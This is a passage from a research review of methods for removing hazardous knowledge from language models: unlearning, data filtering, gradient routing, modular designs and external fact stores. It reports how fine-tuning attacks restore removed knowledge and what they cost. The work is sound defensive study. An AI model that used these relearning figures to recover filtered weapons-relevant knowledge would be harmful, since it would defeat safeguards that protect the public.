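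Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, which forces the changes into the minor ones. They combined this with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of the feed-forward parts perpendicular to their original outputs, and CIR removes widely shared directions from each weight update. The table shows accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of fairly harmless biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. Guessing gives 25 percent. MMLU is a broad test of academic and professional subjects.

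| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning on other facts | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% (no unlearning) | Not applicable | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor directions only | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row is one of the strongest unlearning results so far. The model stayed close to chance on the forget domain after fine-tuning and lost almost no general knowledge. Most of the improvement over MLP Breaking alone came from CIR. Targeting minor directions helped more on a similar computer security test, lowering accuracy after fine-tuning from 37.2 to 31.6 percent. The fine-tuning text covered other facts in the same field, so these scores show that fine-tuning mostly did not bring back the hidden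 knowledge. They don't show how quickly the model would learn the facts from text that states them. Xiao and colleagues also leave jailbreaks and weight compression for later work.

Older methods did much worse on this kind of test. Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning brought back more than 88 percent of what leading methods seemed to have removed. The fine-tuning text can even be about a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that had unlearned the business questions in MMLU and recovered them after training on other fields, such as chemistry.

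*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in several methods. In one experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model had to unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other predictions lowered its accuracy on this material from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the learning rate. Training on the removed material for a single pass brought accuracy back to about 77 percent. Some of that recovery could be new learning, but training on unrelated text also restored accuracy, though more slowly, and the model's internal signals had barely changed during unlearning.

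Stronger unlearning did not reliably solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues made many removal requests in a row or raised the learning rate, some models lost their general abilities along with the target knowledge, and some of these never recovered. They found only one case of forgetting that seemed both permanent and confined to the target. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that better methods can get closer to this goal, but for most existing methods, a low score after unlearning is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

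### Filtering whole documents

Data filtering removes text on the forget domain before pretraining, so the model has much less knowledge of that domain to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens, using the biology covered by WMDP-Bio as the forget domain.

They first used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 papers in the field. They treated any document with at least two of these terms as suspicious, and 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining met this test. The stronger of their two filters deleted all suspicious documents. The weaker one did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed suspicious documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the compute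 used for training.

A model can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

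The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on forget-domain text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, retrains a model so that forget-domain text no longer produces its usual internal signals. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models no knowledge of the forget domain.

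Although 300 million tokens is far more than earlier safeguards could withstand, it is only about 0.05 percent of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than 100 dollars of computing. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think getting it may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, and truly dangerous text should be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much less effective an attack is with poorer text.

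O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on documents with false information about the forget domain. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess, even though its claims were wrong.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A filtered model can still read and reason about biology, much as Merullo and colleagues' edited model could still answer questions when the source was in the prompt.

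This matters for any model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search finds the answer, a person could have found it too, so the model adds little. Their argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the user needs help understanding a paper or combining several.

Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave better protection against several other attacks. But every combination of defenses failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and put the abstract in the prompt.

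### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered text at a smaller scale, token by token. They first labeled sample documents using the internal signals of a larger model, some of which respond specifically to medical content. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. The classifier labeled every token in the pretraining data, and they used the labels in two ways. Loss masking leaves medical tokens out of the loss, as the goldfish loss does with its skipped tokens, but the model still reads them as context. Token removal leaves them out of the loss and also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

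Filtering tokens was more precise than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, filtering between 3 and 50 percent of the text. For the same increase in loss on medical text, token filtering did less harm to the models' predictions of biology papers.

They then compared filtered and unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the damage as a slowdown:

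slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same medical loss.

The slowdown's denominator is the filtered model's effective compute on medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Larger models in this series also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with roughly the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 to one about 84 times smaller, with about 22 million.

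These ratios make the difference in loss look larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss fell as compute^(−0.05), for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean about 56 percent higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown about 19 percent higher. The 7,000-fold figure is also less certain. The models covered only about a 900-fold range of compute, so the figure seems to depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest model.

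The effect was also large on other tests. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities. When models with token filtering answered common health questions in their own words, they were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One of them attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of air temperature.

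Filtering works much less well if the classifier makes mistakes or the developer starts late. Even a small increase in labeling errors substantially reduced the slowdown, and leaving the first 40 percent of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more text, but that also makes the model worse at everything else.

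### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

A model might need to understand a subject to recognize questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

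Rathi and Radford think that the model with token filtering only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, such models should struggle to distinguish one missing subject from another, and small ones did. They could separate medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would find it hard to make it refuse only some kinds of medical questions.

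The result does not apply to all unwanted behavior. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as facts about a virus. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do it from text that no filter would remove.

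### Why filtering has more effect on larger models

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. This may seem surprising, since larger models need fewer examples to learn something and should be better at learning from whatever a filter misses. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in a different kind of model and could trace its source.

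They trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models read sequences of amino acids instead of words and learn to fill in hidden ones. Some trained on proteins from all kinds of organisms, and others on the same collection without viral proteins. Removing every viral protein took out only 0.9 percent of the sequences. A stricter filter that also removed their close relatives took out 4.8 percent.

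In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The score is the rank correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain without viral proteins in training | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
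| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

Filtering lowered the viral score by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters. This is almost equal to the difference between the two viral gains, 0.125, so filtering made practically no difference at 8 million parameters. That is because the smallest model was too weak to learn much about viral proteins even when it trained on them. Filtering affects larger models more mainly because they learn more from the viral data when it is included.

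This fits Huang and colleagues' account of rare material. The domain a developer wants a model to forget is usually a small part of the training data, so even without filtering, a small model loses much of it to gradient interference, while a large model would keep it.

The same pattern holds between families of viruses. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, and this family accounted for about 77 percent of the largest model's added loss among the families with enough test sequences. For most other families, the effect on mutation prediction was too small or too uncertain to establish. This test used only 31 viral datasets and one training run per model, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 36 percent figure is 13 to 60 percent.

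A developer who scales up a filtered model should expect it to gain some ability in the forget domain, even as it falls further behind its unfiltered counterpart. The filtered protein models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, because other proteins follow some of the same rules. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also got better at predicting medical text with size, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

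Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few more in its prompt. Neither they nor Maiwald and colleagues saw this happen, but their largest models had only 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, respectively.

Filtering also did little damage outside the forget domain, changing the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the data, the damage was mostly limited to those families. Feldman's theorem does not settle whether missing examples of one kind hurt predictions about another, but for proteins the effect seems to be small. Subjects that share more ideas, such as medicine and biology, are harder to separate.

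### How the cost of recovery changes with size

Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by fine-tuning their models on viral proteins, which took at most about 80 dollars of computing even for the largest model. The models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain on viral ones. After fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, the largest filtered model made up 63 percent of its original deficit in predicting viral mutations, though the unfiltered model improved even more with the same data.

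Two studies disagree about how recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model (as a share of pretraining compute), but Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more (as a share of pretraining tokens).

The two groups disagree partly because they divide by different quantities. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so pretraining compute rose very steeply with size. The compute needed for recovery could therefore also rise while shrinking as a share of pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues instead trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens.

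Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran an independent experiment that allows the absolute amounts to be compared. They filtered medical documents from the pretraining data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and also trained larger models on more text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The protein figures below are for the strictest filter and the group of viruses on which performance took longest to recover, with compute converted into tokens.

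| Withheld data | Parameters | Tokens needed to recover | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents | 113 million | 130,000 | 0.006% |
| Medical documents | 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% |
| Viral proteins | 150 million | 260 to 390 million | 0.08 to 0.12% |
| Viral proteins | 650 million | 920 million to 1.05 billion | 0.29 to 0.33% |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 790 million to 1.31 billion | 0.25 to 0.42% |

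For medicine, the number of tokens barely changed, so the share fell by a factor of about 12. But each token takes about nine times as much compute in the larger model, so the total compute needed for recovery still rose about sevenfold. The two groups' findings on compute are therefore compatible, because recovery can take more compute in a larger model and still be a smaller share of its pretraining compute.

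The results still differ in the number of tokens needed for recovery. The protein models needed at least twice as many at 650 million parameters as at 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learned faster from each batch but had more to recover, and the second effect was stronger. It is unclear whether the increase continues to 3 billion parameters, because they tested the largest model at only a few points during fine-tuning. Medicine may have behaved differently because of the quality of the filters. The strictest protein filter removed even distant hints about viruses, while a document filter leaves medical sentences throughout the remaining text. A larger model can learn more from those sentences, so it has less to recover.

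The medical figures aren't directly comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two tests measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi's threshold for recovery is the average loss on medical papers, which a model can lower quickly by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which a model has to learn one by one. A model can therefore recover after 100,000 tokens on the first test, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning for about 300 million. Matching an unfiltered model's loss is weak evidence that a filtered model has regained the missing knowledge.

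The choice of test also affects how much better filtering looks than unlearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to reverse token removal as to reverse RMU, an unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many to reverse document filtering.

### Training against the forget domain during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment combined filtering with unlearning. They removed the most medical fifth of the text, then used the most medical part of that fifth as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on these examples. Filtering only withholds text, but the gradient ascent steps also counteract what the model learns about medicine from the remaining documents.

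A 113-million-parameter model trained this way needed three times as many tokens to recover as a model of the same size with filtering alone, and a 1.03-billion-parameter model needed 20 times as many, about 2.1 million. Applying RMU to a filtered model after pretraining raised the requirement by less than half at every size. The added protection only slightly worsened the largest model's performance on general text, although its predictions of correct answers to biology questions got somewhat worse.

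The timing seems to matter because the model has to keep learning useful things while the extra steps work against medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models separate medicine from related subjects earlier in training, so the extra steps do less damage to the rest. They haven't confirmed this by looking inside the models, and they pretrained only one model for each setup. The method slows recovery but doesn't prevent it. In the largest model, 2.1 million tokens reversed the method's effect, only 0.01 percent of the number used in pretraining.

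## Storing knowledge in removable or external parts

Filtering and unlearning both produce a model that lacks a field of knowledge for every user. A vaccine laboratory may need help with virology that a developer would not want to offer the general public, but pretraining a separate filtered model for each kind of customer would multiply the cost. The developer could serve both groups with one model if the knowledge sat in a part of the model that the developer could switch off, or in a database outside it. Memorization sinks do something like this for repeated passages, and other methods attempt it for whole fields or for facts in general.

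### Steering a field into chosen weights

In ordinary training, every token can change every parameter. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, lets a developer specify which parts of a model may learn from which text. Training computes gradients backward through the network, starting from the loss. If a part v of the network feeds into later parts u, gradient routing computes the gradient at v as

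g(v) = Σ α(v, u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over the later parts and α is a weight that the developer sets for each training example. With every α at 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the path, so the example can't change v through it. The forward computation, which produces the model's predictions, stays the same.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. In most of its middle layers, they let the token "California" train only one of the many numbers that each layer passes to the next, while all other tokens trained the model as usual. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number were spellings of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. They call this effect absorption. Once part of a network is useful for predicting one token, it also helps to predict related ones, which leaves less error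 for the rest of the network to correct.

Absorption matters because labels are never complete. A document that a filter misses trains the whole model, but under gradient routing, much of what the model learns from it can still end up in the removable part. Cloud and colleagues tested this by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories. Stories that mention forests or trees were the forget domain, and some of their labels were hidden. Whenever labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than data filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and more so as more text was routed.

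They then tried the method on virology in a model with 700 million parameters, routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the deletion damaged the model generally. After a short repair on web text and a few steps of training on two biology papers, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. This is real evidence of separation, but the effect is fairly small, and training on only two papers simulates a weak attacker.

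### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cleaner version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the forget domain and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Training text | Parts that run | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget domain | All | Only the reserved ones |
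| Labeled as retain domain | All but the reserved ones | Only the others |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. In the original method, blocking a path distorts the gradients of everything before it. Selective gradient masking computes all gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones only at the end, which harms the rest of the model less.

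Shilov and colleagues first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. To measure leakage, they asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish. In one run, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent of the information had leaked into the remaining parameters. With a filter, all of it would have leaked, because the model trains normally on any document the filter misses.

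Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny, but the trend is encouraging because a larger model can learn more from each document that a filter misses. Unlabeled Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved parameters even when nothing forced them to, as absorption predicts.

Two languages are unusually easy to tell apart, so Shilov and colleagues also ran a harder test, removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology, so labeling whole articles misses some of it even when the labels are correct. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, selective gradient masking left the model worse at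 biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter. However, training with selective gradient masking took about 5 or 6 percent more compute to reach the same general performance.

The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover the biology, as did the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. Some of the first model's resistance to relearning may come from its being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, when it had the same general loss, and the two behaved alike in the later stages of fine-tuning.

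### Modules for several fields at once

Selective gradient masking produces two models from one training run, one with knowledge of the forget domain and one without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several fields that a developer can switch on and off separately. The method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

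Each layer of a GRAM model has a large core network in its feed-forward part and one small auxiliary module per field. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

output = E₁(h) + Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h),

where h is the input to that part of the layer, E₁ is the core, Eᵢ is the module for field i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The modules share everything else, including the attention heads. A mixture-of-experts model learns for itself where to send each token, but in GRAM the label on the training text determines which module runs.

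When a batch of training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and the other shared parameters learn from it only with a probability that the developer sets. The other modules neither run nor learn. When a batch contains general text, the core always runs and learns. On some of these batches, one randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core learns to work both with and without modules. At inference, the developer switches on the modules a customer may use and leaves the others off. Someone who releases the weights can delete the modules first.

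Both probabilities involve compromises, which Roland and colleagues measured on children's stories, using story topics in place of fields. They report effective compute as a share of the ordinary model's training compute, so a model at 100 percent predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. When topic batches never changed the shared parameters, the model scored 69 percent on removed topics and 90 percent on general text. When topic batches always changed them, the scores rose to 89 and 97 percent. Training the shared parameters on the removed topics was therefore useful, and isolating those topics completely gave up that benefit.

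The other probability, that a module runs on general text, affects how stable the core is. If no module ever ran on general text, the core scored 98 percent alone but 87 percent with a module on. If a module always ran, the core came to depend on it and scored 79 percent alone. Moderate probabilities avoided both problems.

The table compares GRAM with other methods on the same stories. In the third row, the developer trains a filtered model and then adds an adapter for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget domain.

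| Method | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| Data filtering | 96% | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| Filtering plus adapters | 84% | 93% | 69% | 77% |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 96% | 93% | 84% | 98% |

Even a model that never trained on a topic scores 78 percent on it, because children's stories are so similar. GRAM scores within about two points of filtering in every column. The unlearned model regains nearly all of what it had lost after fine-tuning.

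### Virology, nuclear physics and the effect of scale

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens came in equal parts from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million parameters. Roland and colleagues compared five capability profiles, one with no special field and four with one field each.

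GRAM matched filtering closely in its performance on general text and on the retained field, and it removed the other fields about as well. Filtering needs a separate training run for each profile, so it used five times as much compute. GRAM saves no compute if a developer wants only one profile, but the saving grows with the number of profiles, and four modules allow 16 combinations. The model had never trained with more than one module on, but switching on all four did not weaken its performance on virology.

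Filtering plus adapters matched GRAM in this test with the same training compute, and it is simpler because the base model is an ordinary filtered one. However, the adapters generally interfered with one another when several were on. The methods differed more when Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, in models with 400 million parameters. With all modules off, GRAM scored 60 percent on the removed fields, where lower is better, against 85 percent for both filtering and filtering plus adapters. General performance was 96 percent for GRAM and 99 percent for filtering. Developers rarely have good labels for everything they would like to remove, so GRAM's stronger removal when labels are missing is probably the best reason to prefer it.

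Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion, and kept only virology. As the models grew, filtering removed knowledge of the other fields more thoroughly, which Rathi and Radford had also found. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the field it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size. They had trained the smaller models on extra virology data to offset a weakness in the old procedure, and did not reduce the amount when they fixed that weakness. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of scale. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

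The fine-tuning test was also mild. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens from each removed field for every model size, which is a smaller share of the training data for larger models. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 300 million tokens. Roland and colleagues also measured only loss, and did not test whether the separation survives post-training or whether a model without its cybersecurity module is worse at breaking into computers. Within those limits, GRAM approximates filtering well enough that a developer could expect similar strengths and weaknesses from it, including the model's ability to use information in the prompt.

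### Keeping facts in a database

A developer can also move facts out of the weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up instead of memorizing them. Later work calls these limited memory language models.

In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", the idea that people have birth dates is general knowledge, and the date is specific. Zhao and colleagues store the specific part as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a value: Napoleon, birth date, August 15th, 1769. They had GPT-4o mark such facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller model on the results, and used that model to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million triplets. They then inserted a lookup request before each value in the training text and excluded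 the value from the loss, so a language model trained on this text learned to write the request but was not trained to produce the value. In use, the system pauses when the model writes a request, finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text.

A 382-million-parameter model trained this way wrote biographies in which 31.9 percent of the statements were correct. The same model trained normally on the same text scored 14.0 percent, and Llama 2 7B, about 18 times larger, scored 34.0 percent. On five tests of language understanding, the lookup models did about as well as the normally trained ones. Models of this size can do little reasoning, though, and Zhao and colleagues describe complex reasoning as an open challenge for the method.

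They tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Removing the entries for 5 percent of the data required no further training. Afterward, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never had the information, and the edited model's answers to other questions did not get worse. On the same task, NPO, one of the better unlearning methods, caused some loss of general performance.

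Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined deletion more closely. They deleted a fact, under all its known names, from the 382-million-parameter model's database, then asked the model about it with the database on and with it off. Any correct answer with the database off must come from the weights. The model answered correctly with the database off in 0.11 percent of 12,228 such tests.

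With the database on, the model gave more of the deleted answers. It did so in 0.7 percent of cases with the released database and in 13.6 percent with small databases that Raeesi and Roed filled with similar entries. With those small databases, the model had answered only about a third of the questions correctly before the deletion, so 13.6 percent is roughly two-fifths of its original success rate. For instance, after they deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the lookup found a remaining entry for the seat of government of the "Government of United States". The obvious remedy is to delete similar entries as well, but someone then has to decide how similar an entry must be to be deleted.

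The 0.11 percent figure may also understate how much knowledge the weights hold. When Raeesi and Roed switched the database off, lookups returned "unknown", and a model that receives "unknown" in place of a fact may repeat it. In Zhao and colleagues' own test without the database, the model completed 38.5 percent of short factual statements correctly, compared with 52.0 percent for an ordinary model. Some of those answers are easy to guess from the sentence, and the scoring accepted a correct word anywhere in the first five. Still, the gap between 0.11 and 38.5 percent is large, and Raeesi and Roed did not try to recover deleted facts by fine-tuning. The weights clearly hold less knowledge than an ordinary model's, but how much less is uncertain.

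### Lookup tables inside the model

Engram, a memory design that DeepSeek published in January 2026, stores vectors (the lists of numbers that a network computes with) instead of readable facts. At certain layers, the last few tokens determine which rows of a large table the model reads, and a gate sets how much of the result to add to the model's internal signal. A lookup takes the same time however big the table is. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported slowdown of only about 2 percent from attaching a 100-billion-parameter table to a 4-billion-parameter model.

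Engram learns its table during pretraining, so a large table takes a lot of compute to train. Cheng and colleagues filled most of their table before training the new model. They took the million most common sequences of two, three and four tokens, ran each through an already trained model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and saved its internal activations. The new model looks up the longest saved sequence that matches the most recent tokens, and uses an Engram table if none matches.

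The table shows scores for models with 2.8 billion trainable parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The baseline has no lookup memory.

| Test (score in percent) | Baseline | Engram | Memory Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests | 51.95 | 52.43 | 53.86 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 42.98 | 45.22 | 48.19 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.12 | 36.09 | 37.03 |
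| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 34.74 | 34.55 | 35.98 |

The memory did not lower scores on tests that involve some reasoning, and Memory Grafting improved all nine scores. In smaller models with 0.92 billion trainable parameters, Engram alone scored 45.03 percent, slightly below the baseline's 45.62 percent, while Memory Grafting scored 46.98 percent.

None of this shows that a developer could remove knowledge by deleting entries from such a table. Cheng and colleagues aimed to improve models, and their main experiments measure what the memory adds, not what a model loses when an entry is deleted. The entries correspond to common phrases, not to facts. Deleting the row for a virus's name would probably make the name harder to process, but the model could still have facts about the virus in its ordinary weights. In Engram's own table, several phrases can share a row, so a deletion could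 also affect unrelated text. A table limited to the most common phrases also leaves out most of the long tail, where much dangerous knowledge is likely to be.

### Adding experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual single feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. A developer can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token.

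If facts take up parameters while reasoning takes computation, adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model should help mainly with facts. Jelassi and colleagues argued for this in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), finding that the amount such a model can memorize depends on its total number of parameters, not the number it uses per token. Nikolić's measurements of large open models fit this finding only loosely, since those models recalled famous texts less well than their total size would suggest.

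*MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) built on this work with a router that needs less computation. An ordinary router compares each token's full internal signal with every expert, so with very many experts, the routing can take more computation than the experts themselves. The *MoRE* router first compresses the signal from h numbers to a much smaller number, r, which allows up to about h/r times as many experts for the same computation. In tests with invented names and phone numbers, the models with more experts memorized more entries at every size.

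The results were less clear-cut with real text. The table compares models that were trained on 40 billion tokens and use nearly the same amount of computation per token. The first two rows are tests of recall.

| Test | 128 experts | 1,536 experts | 1,024 experts | 8,192 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 16.6 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| Real search questions (Natural Questions) | 6.9 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
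| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 36.9 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 42.3 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 56.3 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 51.7 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that extra experts improve recall and leave reasoning intact. Their results support the claim about reasoning better than the claim about recall. In the smaller pair of models, the trivia score rose by 22 percent of its starting value. Guessing on HellaSwag gives 25 percent because each question has four options, and the part of the score above that level rose by 45 percent. In the larger pair, recall barely moved, possibly because 40 billion tokens is too little text for a model of nearly 8 billion parameters. These tests also separate facts from reasoning poorly, because knowing how the world works also helps a model answer science questions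 and choose sensible continuations. The invented phone numbers are much better evidence that experts add storage.

Adding experts gives a model more storage but does not make the stored knowledge removable. Developers usually train the router to spread work evenly over the experts, because an idle expert wastes capacity. Knowledge of a subject such as virology therefore need not be in any single expert. Roland and colleagues also cite earlier findings that experts left to specialize on their own do not reliably divide up by subject, so GRAM assigns modules by label.

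### Whether a small core could reason without the facts

Together, these designs suggest a model with a small core that does the reasoning and a large detachable store of facts. A developer could update the store, restrict it or delete from it without retraining the core.

The best evidence that knowledge can be stored separately comes from tests of individual facts. A 382-million-parameter model with a database wrote biographies almost as accurately as a 7-billion-parameter model. Two other results also support this. Merullo and colleagues' edit spared logical reasoning, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use biology papers in the prompt. A detachable store seems realistic for names, dates and places.

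Biographical questions suit a database unusually well because, unlike many real questions, they already contain the entity and usually the relation. A doctor who sees a patient with a fever and a rash has to think of possible diseases before looking any of them up, and someone who has never heard of a disease won't search for it. A model with a core that holds no knowledge would have the same problem. Better search could help by matching symptoms to diseases directly, but Zhao and colleagues exclude questions that require several linked facts from the scope of their method. They also store only triplets, which can hold the date of a discovery but not the practical judgment involved in repeating it.

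Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic, which suggests that some skills use the same weights as stored facts. Other skills build on memorized examples, like the sums of rare characters in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

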